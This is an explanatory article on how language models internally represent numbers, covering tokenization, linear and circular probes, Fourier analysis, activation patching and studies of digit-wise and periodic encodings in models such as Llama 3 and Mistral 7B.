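# How language models encode numbers: digits, periodic features and helices

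## How a language model holds a number, and how researchers read it

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given "375 + 20 =", it will usually continue with "395", although nobody programmed a rule for addition into it. The network represents text, including numerals, as long lists of values that change from one stage of processing to the next. These lists must differ in some way between 375 and 374, and researchers who study number encoding want to know how. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that examines the internal computations of neural networks as well as their outputs.

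The first studies looked for a direction along which numbers grow, like the marks on a ruler, and found one that gave only a number's approximate size. Later, Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, recovered separate decimal digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described numbers as points on a helix, a shape that combines a straight line with one or more circles. Most of the evidence comes from openly released models with 1 to 13 billion parameters (the values adjusted during training), because anyone can inspect and edit these models' internals.

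### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, and gives the model the index of each token rather than the characters. Models differ in how their tokenizers split numbers. Llama 3 has one token for every integer from 0 to 999, so 375 is a single token, while Mistral 7B has one token per digit and receives 3, 7 and 5 in succession. Older models are less regular. GPT-3's vocabulary came from an algorithm that merges frequent character sequences, and Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, found no clear pattern in which three-digit strings it contains. For example, 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. GPT-J has single tokens for 0 to 361 and Pythia-6.9B for 0 to 557. Single-digit tokens and tokens of up to three digits are both still in use. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware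 Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, count Qwen among the single-digit models and group OpenAI's open models with the newer Llama versions.

Even a vocabulary with every three-digit number has to split longer ones. GPT-3.5 groups digits in threes from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. When Singh and Strouse inserted commas to force grouping from the right, the model's accuracy on sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6 to 97.8 percent. The split also affects how much of an answer a model must compute at once. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives the example of 347 + 231, where a model with multi-digit tokens has to produce the whole answer in one pass, while a model with single-digit tokens has to produce only the next digit. A mechanism found in one kind of model may therefore be absent from the other.

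A token's index carries no information about numerical value. The model uses it to look up an embedding, a list of values that it learned for that token during training, and this list is the starting point for the token's hidden state. In Llama 3 8B a hidden state has 4,096 values. The network revises it in a series of layers, each of which contains two components that add their output to what is already there:

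new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It computes thousands of weighted sums of the hidden state, passes each through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a combination of the results back to the hidden state. Each weighted sum, together with its nonlinear function, is called a neuron. Researchers also call the hidden state the residual stream because every component adds its output to it. After the last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities.

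In "375 + 20 =" the model computes those scores at the final token, "=", so information about 375 has to reach that position through attention. In Mistral 7B, the hidden state at the token 5 can represent 375 only after attention has brought in information from the 3 and the 7. For this reason Levy and Geva read each number at its last token and left the earliest layers out of their averages.

### Three formats for 375

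A hidden state with several thousand values could store a number in many ways. The simplest is as a position on a line. The line can have a linear scale, where 375 lies halfway between 350 and 400, or a logarithmic one, where equal distances represent equal ratios. A digit-wise format stores 3, 7 and 5 in separate parts of the hidden state. A periodic format places the number on circles. On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T, so its position depends only on the remainder when n is divided by T. For 375, the remainders on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 are 1, 0, 5 and 75.

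| Number | Line | Digits | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 | 375 | 3, 7, 5 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 270° |
| 376 | 376 | 3, 7, 6 | 0° | 72° | 216° | 273.6° |
| 475 | 475 | 4, 7, 5 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 270° |

A hidden state can hold each circle in a pair of directions, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine. Such a pair is a Fourier feature. For period 2, the sine is zero at every integer, so the circle shrinks to two points, one for even numbers and one for odd. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a small model in which this even-odd split and a circle of period 5 together place the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism.

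The table's last row shows that 375 and 475 fall at the same point on all four circles, as do any two numbers that differ by a multiple of 100. A line or a circle with a longer period therefore has to encode the hundreds. In a helix, the linear component does this.

The digit and circle formats are easy to confuse because they agree on the units digit, which is the remainder mod 10, but they differ at the tens. If the tens digit has its own ten-step circle, every number from 370 to 379 sits at 252°, the angle for 7, and 380 jumps to 288°. On the circle of period 100, the angle advances by 3.6° with every step from 370 to 380.

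The formats suit different tasks. Comparing 375 with 291 on a line takes one subtraction. With digits, the comparison starts at the hundreds and moves to the tens only if the hundreds tie. Circles work poorly for comparison because they wrap around. On a circle with period 100, 291 is at 327.6° and 375 is at 270°, so the smaller number has the larger angle.

For addition the circles do better. Digits need carrying, as in 375 + 48, where 5 + 8 gives a 3 and also changes the tens. On a circle the two angles add and full turns drop out. With period 10, 180° + 288° comes to 468°, which is the same as 108°, the angle of 3. With period 100, 270° + 172.8° leads to 82.8°, the angle of 23. The sum is 423, and no carry was necessary. Since a network stores cosines and sines and not the angles themselves, it has to get the same result from products, by an identity such as

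cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

This way of adding is called the Clock algorithm. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, prove that the rule holds on every circle independently, and that multiplication has no equally simple rule because each circle of a product depends on several circles of each factor. They studied formats that engineers design and feed into a model, so their proof shows what a periodic format permits, and experiments are needed to find out what an ordinary model has learned.

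Noise affects some formats more than others. Levy and Geva give the example of 120 on a line, where an error of 1 percent is enough to turn it into 121. For 375, the same relative error is almost 4. If each digit has its own circle, neighbouring digits are 36° apart, so rounding to the nearest digit removes an error of 1 percent of a turn, or 3.6°. On a circle of period 100, 3.6° is a whole step, so short periods are safer when the units digit must be exact. But with digit circles, an error too large for rounding to remove can turn 375 into 475, whereas moderate noise on a line always leaves the result nearby. A model's arithmetic mistakes can therefore help reveal which format it uses.

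### Reading a hidden state

The standard tool for reading numbers is a probe, a small predictor that researchers train to recover a chosen quantity from hidden states. They run the model on many numbers, save the hidden state for each, and fit the probe to these examples without changing the model. A linear magnitude probe estimates the number or its logarithm with a weighted sum of the values in the hidden state. A circular probe computes two such sums, one for a cosine and one for a sine, then converts them into an angle and the angle into a digit or remainder.

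Levy and Geva fitted their probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on 200 others. A good score on the training numbers alone would mean little, because a weighted sum over 4,096 values has more weights than there are training examples and can usually match even random labels. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also recommend training the same probe on random labels and comparing its score with the score on the real labels.

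For a quantity such as size, the usual score is R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and a probe that always guesses the mean has an R² of 0. A probe can have a high R² and still rarely identify the exact integer. The integers from 0 to 999 have a standard deviation of about 289, so a probe with a typical error of 10 still reaches an R² of about 0.999. If its errors follow a bell curve, its output will round to the correct integer only about one time in 25. The first linear probes for number size likewise had high correlation but low exact accuracy.

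Discussions of these probes use "linear" in two senses. A quantity may be linear because it rises steadily with the number, or because a weighted sum is enough to read it from the hidden state. The cosine with period 10 is linear only in the second sense. As n goes from 0 to 5, it falls from 1 through 0.81, 0.31, −0.31 and −0.81 to −1, and then it rises again, so it doesn't track the size of n. But if the hidden state has a direction for it, a weighted sum recovers it exactly. A circular probe is therefore linear in the second sense until its last step, which converts the result to an angle.

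In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) encountered the same ambiguity in the word "linear" with circles for weekdays and months. They call these circles linear because they lie in a flat subspace of few dimensions, but non-linear because that subspace has more than one dimension. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah proposed calling features linear if they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling up. A circle can satisfy both conditions, so under this definition the discovery of circles refutes only the claim that every feature is a single direction, not the broader idea that models represent things linearly.

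A linear probe for magnitude can succeed even if the model has no separate direction for size, because the probe can estimate size from periodic features or digits. For the numbers 0 to 99, a single sine wave of period 100 accounts for about 61 percent of the variance in value, and adding waves of periods 50, 33⅓ and 25 raises the share. Digits can suffice too, since a number is a weighted sum of its digits, as in 375 = 100 × 3 + 10 × 7 + 5. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) raises the same problem for grammar, where a probe for a word's grammatical category may instead be detecting which word it is.

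A probe needs a target that the researcher picks in advance, but the discrete Fourier transform can reveal repeating patterns without one. It compares a sequence with each of a fixed set of waves by multiplying the two term by term and averaging the products. The average is large if the sequence and the wave rise and fall together; otherwise, the products cancel out.

Suppose one value in the hidden state is 5, 3, 5, 3 for the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3. Multiplying these values by the matching values of a wave and averaging the products gives the strength of that wave. The constant wave 1, 1, 1, 1 gives 4, the mean. The period-4 cosine 1, 0, −1, 0 and sine 0, 1, 0, −1 both give 0. The period-2 wave 1, −1, 1, −1 gives (5 − 3 + 5 − 3)/4 = 1. The sequence is therefore 4 plus the period-2 wave, and a plot of the strengths, with the mean left out, has a single spike at period 2.

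To apply this to a model, researchers line up the hidden states for consecutive numbers, transform each of the thousands of values separately and average the strengths. Kantamneni and Tegmark used 360 numbers for GPT-J because 360 has many divisors, so many periods fit into the sequence a whole number of times. Spikes at short periods are good evidence of repetition, but spikes at long periods are weaker evidence because a steady rise also produces them. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3 rises without repeating, but its transform is non-zero at periods 4 and 2, and larger at period 4.

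### Testing whether the model uses it

Neither a probe nor a Fourier spike shows that a quantity affects the model's answers. For example, a model that labels numbers as even or odd could have a last hidden state with a single value, Z, equal to 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd. If the model gives "even" a score of 0 and "odd" a score of Z − 2, the score for "odd" is always −2 or −1. The model therefore always answers "even", but a probe on Z identifies odd numbers without error. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) contains a toy case of this form. Barez and colleagues point out that a real model's hidden state may also contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later component uses.

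Researchers therefore change the hidden state and observe how the output changes. In activation patching, they copy internal values from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend using two prompts that differ only in the property being studied. For addition, these could be "37 + 20 =" and "52 + 20 =". The researcher saves the hidden state at 37 in the first run and inserts it in place of the hidden state at 52 in the second. If the output moves from 72 towards 57, the copied state contained the information the model needed to distinguish 37 from 52. Kantamneni and Tegmark measure this shift by how much the logit of the first prompt's answer rises, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts.

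Patching a whole hidden state shows where the information is but reveals little about its format. To test a hypothesis about the format, researchers can insert only the part of the state that it describes, such as a reconstruction from a line and four circles, and compare the effect with that of the full state. They can also edit the state so that the hypothesis predicts one specific wrong answer. Levy and Geva reverse both directions of the circle for the tens digit, which rotates it by half a turn and so shifts the digit by five. If the model relies on that circle, 375 should become 325.

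Ablation removes a component to see what the model loses. Zero ablation sets its values to zero. Mean ablation substitutes their average over many inputs, which Heimersheim and Nanda consider slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. To ablate one direction w and leave the rest of a hidden state h alone, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along w:

h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

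If ablating a component lowers accuracy, that suggests the component was necessary in that setting. Patching the component from a correct run into an altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer, and a component can pass one test and fail the other.

A null result from ablation is hard to interpret because other parts of the network may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backup components made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. Similarly, if a model represents 375 both on a line and on circles, it may still add correctly after a researcher erases the line, even if it normally uses both.

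## Linear probes that look for the size of a number

Researchers were reading the size of numbers from neural networks before today's large language models existed. In *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined a question-answering network that could find the longest field goal in a report on an American football game, although its training data never labelled one number as larger than another. They suspected that the information came from the network's starting embeddings, so they trained probes on several kinds of embedding. Of these, word2vec and GloVe have one fixed list of values per word, ELMo computes its lists from characters, and BERT computes them from fragments of words.

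Wallace and colleagues trained probes to predict a number's value from its embedding, using a random 80 percent of the integers in a range for training and the rest for testing. For 0 to 999, a three-layer probe had a root mean squared error of 13.5 with ELMo, 13.8 with GloVe, 18.8 with word2vec and 29.0 with BERT. With random vectors the error was 293, about the same as always guessing the mean. The embeddings therefore contained a good deal of information about size.

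However, probes trained on integers from −500 to 500 failed outside that range. A probe on BERT predicted values near 500 for most larger numbers, and with word2vec the predictions fell as the numbers rose. If the probes had found an evenly spaced scale in the embeddings, their predictions should have kept rising past 500. Wallace and colleagues also trained a probe on the output of a character-reading network with random weights. Its error was 9.7, lower than with any of the four pre-trained embeddings. The random network could only pass on which characters were in which positions, so the probe itself must have learned to work out the value from them.

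### Probing LLaMA-2 and Mistral

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Understand Numbers, at Least Partially*, looked for the same quantity in the hidden states of LLaMA-2 7B and 13B. They later added Mistral 7B and several tests of whether the models use the quantity, and renamed the paper *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*. LLaMA-2 and Mistral both use one token per digit.

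The models read questions such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?" Both numbers in a question had the same length, from 2 to 10 digits. There were 1,000 questions for each length, 9,000 in total, of which 80 percent were used to train the probes and 10 percent for the final test. The numbers differed in size by a factor of up to a billion, so on a linear scale the ten-digit numbers would outweigh all the others. The probes therefore predicted the logarithm to base 2, which increases by 1 each time a number doubles and runs from 3.3 for the number 10 to 33.2 for the largest ten-digit number.

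For each layer, Zhu and colleagues fitted a linear magnitude probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (log₂ n − h · w − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where h is the hidden state for the number n. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the training examples. They set λ to 0.1.

The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, including the first, and R² was also high. The middle layers gave the best results. LLaMA-2 13B did no better than the 7B model, while Mistral 7B, which was also better at addition, did better than both. Subtraction questions showed the same pattern. The probe's weights were spread over the whole hidden state, so the models don't seem to reserve a few dimensions for numbers.

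The probes were less successful at recovering exact values. In the first version of the paper, the probes for LLaMA-2 recovered the exact integer less than 5 percent of the time at every layer. The later version used a more lenient measure, the share of predictions within 1 percent of the true number, which stayed below 50 percent at every layer of every model. Zhu and colleagues suggested that the models compress numbers with some loss. But the probes also missed small numbers that the models then added correctly, so the models must have kept those exact numbers in some form, whether in the hidden state that the probe read or in the hidden states of the separate digit tokens.

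### How little a high R² requires

High R² and low exactness are compatible because most of the variation among numbers lies in their leading digits. Zhu and colleagues do not calculate how much, but it is easy to do. A run of N consecutive integers has a variance of (N² − 1)/12. For 0 to 999 this is about 83,333. Now suppose that a probe can read only the hundreds digit and guesses the middle of each hundred, for example 349.5 for every number from 300 to 399. Its squared error is on average the variance of 100 consecutive integers, which is about 833. This gives

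R² = 1 − 833/83,333 ≈ 0.99

with a typical error of √833, or about 29. A probe without any information about tens and units therefore has an almost perfect score. Only one in ten of its guesses is within 1 percent of the true number, and after rounding only one in a hundred is exactly right.

When Wallace and colleagues replaced their three-layer probe with a linear one, the typical error on numbers from 0 to 999 was 21.5 for ELMo, 23.3 for GloVe, 29.0 for word2vec and 64.4 for BERT. The linear probe on word2vec was thus as accurate as a guess based only on the hundreds digit. Even BERT's error, more than twice as large, corresponds to an R² of 0.95.

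On the logarithmic scale of Zhu and colleagues, the number of digits is enough. Assume that numbers are uniformly distributed within each length, which is close to how they sampled them. A number with k digits is then 10^(k−1) times a factor u between 1 and 10, so

log₂ n = (k − 1) log₂ 10 + log₂ u

The first part depends only on the length. With nine equally common lengths, k has a variance of (9² − 1)/12 = 6.67, and multiplying by (log₂ 10)² gives 73.6. The second part is what remains unknown to a probe that sees only the length. Integrating over u gives it a variance of 0.72. The best such probe therefore has

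R² = 1 − 0.72/(73.6 + 0.72) ≈ 0.99

and a correlation of 0.995. It would assign about 4,750 to every four-digit number and be wrong by a typical factor of 1.8. About one in a hundred of its guesses would be within 1 percent.

The figures below use the same total variance, 74.3, to show how close to 1 R² must be for a probe to be precise. They assume that the probe's errors on the logarithmic scale are normally distributed.

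| R² | Typical error | Predictions within 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | factor of 1.82 | 1% |
| 0.999 | factor of 1.21 | 4% |
| 0.9999 | factor of 1.06 | 13% |
| 0.99999 | factor of 1.02 | 40% |

A probe could have an R² of 0.99999 with just under half of its predictions within 1 percent of the true value. The same gap between R² and accuracy appears in later work. For example, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) reports an R² above 0.998 for predictions too noisy to rank numbers of similar size.

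This also explains why probes on the first layers scored so well. When Zhu and colleagues plotted the predictions from an early layer of LLaMA-2 against the true values, numbers of the same length formed horizontal bands. The probe was mostly detecting how many digits a number had, which is enough for an R² of about 0.99. By layer 10 the bands had disappeared and the predictions lay close to the true values. In late layers the predictions scattered again.

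The middle layers must therefore contain more than a number's length, and a control experiment supports this. For each question, Zhu and colleagues drew a random number c with as many digits as the two numbers in the question, and trained probes to predict c. Since c was not in the model's input, a probe could estimate its size only from its length. Probes for the numbers in the question had consistently smaller errors than probes for c, so the hidden states also contained information about the leading digits. Before the model had read the second number, probes for it did about as badly as probes for c.

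A further experiment shows how little R² responds to a loss of precision. Zhu and colleagues probed eight-digit numbers at each digit token for the value of the digits so far. In 12345678, the target is 12 at the second token, 123 at the third, and so on. The share of predictions within 1 percent of the target fell considerably towards the end of the number, though less in Mistral than in LLaMA-2, while the correlation and R² hardly changed.

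### Why a more flexible probe did no better

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the hidden state, so it could in principle miss a quantity that the model stores non-linearly. Zhu and colleagues therefore also trained MLP probes with a hidden layer of 256 neurons, which can represent many non-linear functions. The MLP probes had no clear advantage over the linear probes at any layer and were often slightly worse. Zhu and colleagues concluded that the models encode numbers linearly, or at least nearly so.

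This conclusion is reasonable for log₂ n, but it does not extend to other quantities that the hidden state may hold, because both the linear probe and the MLP probe were trained to predict log₂ n. Suppose that a hidden state contains a noisy estimate of a number's size and, in two other directions, an exact circle of period 10. Both probes would find the noisy estimate, but the circle would help neither of them, because a number's units digit is almost unrelated to its size. The units digit becomes useful only when the rest of the hidden state has already narrowed the number down to about ten candidates. The two probes would therefore get nearly equal scores, as they did in the experiment, without revealing the circle.

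The training target also gives very little weight to the later digits. On the logarithmic scale, the squared error is 0.00000006 if a probe reads 5678 as 5679, and 0.055, around 850,000 times as large, if it reads 5678 as 6678. Decoding every digit would improve an MLP probe's score by too little to notice above the remaining noise, so training does little to make the probe learn them.

It would also have had only 7,200 training questions to learn from, while its first layer has more than a million weights because each hidden state of the 7B models has 4,096 values. In these conditions a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments in which non-linear probes scored well on both real and random labels, whereas linear probes had a larger gap between the two. The paper also describes the opposite argument, that only the most powerful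 probe gives a fair estimate of how much information is present, but neither position helps if the probe is trained to predict the wrong quantity.

The success of linear probes doesn't show which format a model uses either, because a weighted sum of digits or slow waves can also estimate size. To tell the formats apart, researchers had to train probes on other targets or build a different structure into them. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built sine waves into their probes in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*. These probes recovered exact integers from embeddings far more often than the regression on log size did, and the researchers took this to contradict the linear account.

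### Steering the answer

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the direction they had found affects what the model writes. They used probes that estimate the size of the model's own answer from its hidden states, which worked even when the answer was wrong. Adding a positive multiple of the probe's weight vector w to a hidden state raises the probe's estimate. If the model uses that direction to represent the size of its answer, the answer should also become larger.

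Changing the model's activations often changed its answer. In one example, Mistral 7B had to add 2936 and 3519, which makes 6455, but changing the activations in layers 14 to 19 made it answer 12515. The same change in layers 0 to 5 produced meaningless strings of letters, and in layers 25 to 30 it had no effect, perhaps because the model had already moved the information it needed elsewhere. The change also had to cover several layers at once. The success rate reached 69.8 percent with five consecutive layers, and the best rate was 73 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that if the change covers too few layers, the others undo it.

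The 73 percent success rate counts any answer larger than the original as a success. If the original answer was 6455, both 6456 and 60000 would have counted. An edit that only scrambled the answer might produce a larger number about half the time, so the rate is less far above chance than it seems. However, subtracting the vector made answers smaller, with a similar pattern across layers, which a general tendency of damaged models to write large numbers could not explain. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that something along this direction influences the approximate size of the answer.

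For exact values the result was negative. To move the probe's reading from o to a chosen value o + o′, one adds

d = o′ w / ‖w‖²

to the hidden state. Since w · w = ‖w‖², this raises the reading by exactly o′. The probe then reports the new value, but the model went on to give the old answer. Levy and Geva tried a targeted version of this edit on Llama 3 8B and obtained the intended number in less than 1 percent of cases. Zhu and colleagues suspected that adding a vector pushes the hidden state out of the region where the model normally keeps it, and that one should rotate the state instead. Rotation is what a circular code would require, although they did not pursue the idea.

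### Signs of separate digits

In another experiment on Mistral 7B, Zhu and colleagues used activation patching on the sum 5678 + 1234. They took hidden states at layer 8 from a run with 9999 as the first number and copied them into the original run, either for all four digit tokens or for one at a time.

| Token patched | Answer | Matching sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6912 | 5678 + 1234 |
| 5 | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
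| 6 | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| 7 | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| 8 | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |
| All four | 11233 | 9999 + 1234 |

Patching the token 7 raised the answer from 6912 to 6932, exactly as if the 7 had been a 9. Every other single patch also changed one digit of the first number and left the other digits unchanged.

The patch at the token 8 is the most informative. In the run with 9999, the hidden state at the last digit can draw on all four digits, and a linear probe can read a value close to 9999 from it. If the model took the number's size from that position, copying the state should have moved the answer towards 11233. Instead the answer rose by 1, so it depended on the single digit and not on the size information in the copied state. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model recomputes the value at every new position instead of reusing earlier results. They also found that patches at the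 last digit had an unexpectedly strong effect in early layers, which they could not explain.

The models' mistakes offer similar evidence. Zhu and colleagues had the models add eight-digit numbers and compared their answers with the sums of the probe's readings for the two inputs. The probe's sums were never exact, but they were always roughly right except in the late layers of LLaMA-2, while some of the models' answers were far off. Noise in a linear encoding of a number's size would explain only small errors. A wrong leading digit could explain the large ones, since it can put an answer off by millions.

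The patching table covers only one sum, however, and Mistral can collect the digits 5, 6, 7 and 8 from four different tokens, so the result does not show that any single hidden state contains all four. Llama 3 reads a number like 375 as one token, so if it uses the digits, it has to store them together.

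## Arithmetic mistakes and probes for decimal digits

A model's wrong answers give a first clue to whether it stores numbers as digits. Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, each with a total below 1,000, and most wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the units digit. GPT-4o made similar mistakes in sums of 15 numbers. Llama 3 writes any total from 0 to 999 as one token, so its mistakes did not come from writing digits one at a time.

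Levy and Geva found that when language models get 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833 wrong, they are more likely to give answers like 823 and 633 than answers like 831 and 834. If the models represented numbers as points on a line, with some noise, most wrong answers would be close to the correct total.

They also asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers is larger, using pairs from 0 to 999 that differ in only one digit, such as 121 and 171.

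| Digit that differs | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 4,232 | 259 | 94% |
| Tens | 4,351 | 140 | 97% |
| Hundreds | 4,054 | 356 | 92% |

Llama 3 got 140 of the tens pairs and 356 of the hundreds pairs wrong, far more than it would if it instead read both numbers from a line, with normally distributed errors, and chose the larger reading. To get 259 of the units pairs wrong, such a model would have to misjudge the difference between two numbers by about 1.3 on average. Numbers that differ in the tens are at least 10 apart, more than seven times that error, so the model should almost never confuse them, and pairs that differ in the hundreds should be even easier. The prediction is nearly the same for a logarithmic line, where the noise grows with the number.

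These results are evidence against the idea that the model relies on a single noisy line. They do not prove that it misreads stored digits, because a wrong carry also shifts the total by a multiple of 10 or 100. In a sum of seven numbers, one column can carry up to 6 into the next.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models writing a sum from left to right use only the next column to predict a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether 1 carries into the hundreds depends on the units. A model that ignores the units must guess whether the answer begins with 3 or 4. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B did poorly in just these cases, as did Llama 3 8B with six-digit numbers, where it needs two tokens for the answer. Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, so a model that guesses half of these cases correctly should get the first digit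 right about 95 percent of the time. Baeumel and colleagues estimate 97.4 percent because they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally common. Without a worked example in the prompt, Mistral reached 94.6 percent and Gemma 97.1 percent.

Much larger models make carrying mistakes too. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were wrong carries from columns that added up to 9 or 10, while most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's came from misaligning the digits of the two numbers.

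Models can be wrong by a round number even when the input contains no digits to misread or carry. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) tests models on counting identical items. Once the sequence was too long for Gemini 3.7 Flash to count reliably, 32 of its 47 wrong answers were exactly 100 too low. The error may have occurred in the reasoning text the model writes before answering.

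The error pattern also doesn't distinguish digits from other periodic formats. A number that is off by 100 has the same position as the correct answer on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so a model that uses such circles could make the same mistake. Levy and Geva therefore examined the hidden states.

### A circle for each digit

In base b, the circular probe's target for the digit d is the point

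circle(d) = (cos(2πd/b), sin(2πd/b))

In matrix form, the probe's two weighted sums of a hidden state h are P h, where P has two rows. Levy and Geva chose P to minimise

Σ ‖P h − circle(d)‖²

over the training numbers. To read a digit from a new hidden state, they computed the angle of the point P h and multiplied it by b/2π. In base 10, this amounts to dividing the angle by 36°. Each digit position has its own probe, and so do each layer and each base.

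The following outputs are invented, but they show how three probes would decode 375.

| Digit | Target point | Probe output | Angle | Angle ÷ 36° | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | (−0.31, 0.95) | (−0.40, 0.85) | 115° | 3.2 | 3 |
| Tens | (−0.31, −0.95) | (−0.25, −0.90) | 254° | 7.1 | 7 |
| Units | (−1, 0) | (−0.92, 0.11) | 173° | 4.8 | 5 |

None of the outputs matches its target, but all three readings round to the correct digit. The reading depends only on the output's angle, so the output's length does not affect it.

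Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the numbers up to 2,000, one at a time and without any task, and trained probes to recover the decimal digits from the models' internal representations. Averaged over the layers from the third onwards, the probes recovered every digit for 91 percent of new numbers in Llama and 92 percent in Mistral. In the best layer, accuracy reached 96 percent for Llama, and the probes made no errors on Mistral's 200 test numbers. The Llama probes also worked to some extent on number words, although they were trained only on numerals. For the words from "zero" to "fifty", accuracy peaked at 68.6 percent, in layer 14.

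A circular probe could impose a circle on hidden states that have none, but testing it on new numbers guards against this. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a similar probe read the units digit correctly in 84 percent of cases from the embeddings of a model trained on nine-digit addition, and in 11 percent, which is close to chance, for a model trained on three-digit addition. But a low score does not prove that the digits are absent. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) describes small models that add well even though circular probes cannot find the digits of their answers, probably because these models store the digits in a different form.

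### Base 10 and other bases

If the probes worked only because they are flexible, they should do about as well in other bases. To test this, Levy and Geva trained probes to read the digits of the same numbers in bases 2 to 14, and others to read the whole value from one circle with 2,000 steps. The table gives the share of numbers with every digit correct, again averaged over layers, for some of these bases.

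| Base | Digits needed | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | up to 11 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 5 | up to 5 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 7 | up to 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 9 | up to 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 10 | up to 4 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 11 | up to 4 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 12 | up to 4 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2000 | 1 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

Base 2 is at a disadvantage because up to eleven digits have to be correct at once. Bases 7, 9, 11 and 12 need as many digits as base 10, so they are a fairer comparison. Their scores are at most 0.12. The test with 2,000 steps is much stricter than the others because one step on that circle is only 0.18°, compared with 36° in base 10. Its low score shows that the reading is imprecise, but the hidden states may still contain information about size.

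Probes for base 5 digits do far better than probes for any other base except 10. Levy and Geva note this but do not explain it. Separate ten-step circles for the decimal digits cannot explain it either. The last digit in base 5 is the remainder mod 5, which is the same for 2 and 7. But 2 and 7 are opposite each other on the ten-step circle, and a weighted sum turns opposite points into opposite results, so it cannot put them at the same place on a five-step circle. The hidden state must contain another pattern for the units digit, such as a circle of period 5.

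The other base-5 digits require still more of the hidden state, because they depend on several decimal digits together. The second digit from the right counts fives, so it changes between 24 and 25 and between 29 and 30. If a hidden state were simply a sum of separate codes for the hundreds, tens and units, a probe for this digit could at best use the tens digit and land halfway between two candidates, which would make it right about half the time. For the next digit, which counts twenty-fives, the same reasoning gives about a quarter. The probes could then recover at most about a quarter of all numbers in full, but they recovered 67 percent in Llama and 72 percent in Mistral. The hidden states must therefore also contain patterns that depend on several digits jointly. These could be waves of the whole number with periods such as 25, 50 or 100, and the later work on GPT-J describes waves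 of this kind.

### Earlier evidence for the units digit

In *Successor Heads* (2023), Gould, Ong and colleagues had already found features for the units digit. Attention components have several heads that work in parallel. A successor head turns a token into the next item of its sequence, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday" or 1 into 2. Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models, and studied one in Pythia-1.4B in detail.

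They analysed the output of the model's first MLP, on which this head acts, with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each list of values from a few features out of a larger set. For numbers below 100, the feature that mattered most for finding the successor was usually shared by numbers with the same units digit, such as 3, 23 and 93. A linear probe for the units digit, trained separately on the numbers from 0 to 500, found similar directions. It also gave the right result for 94 of 102 other tokens, including number words, months and Roman numerals, treating "February" as a 2, for example.

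Gould and colleagues then edited these features. When they took "fifth", subtracted the feature for 5 and added the one for 7, the head's top output was "eighth". For the numbers from 20 to 29, such edits worked 89 percent of the time when the new digit was larger. Edits to a smaller digit often failed. When they tried to replace the 5 in 35 with a 3, for example, 43 received a high score, so the head must also use information about size that these features do not contain.

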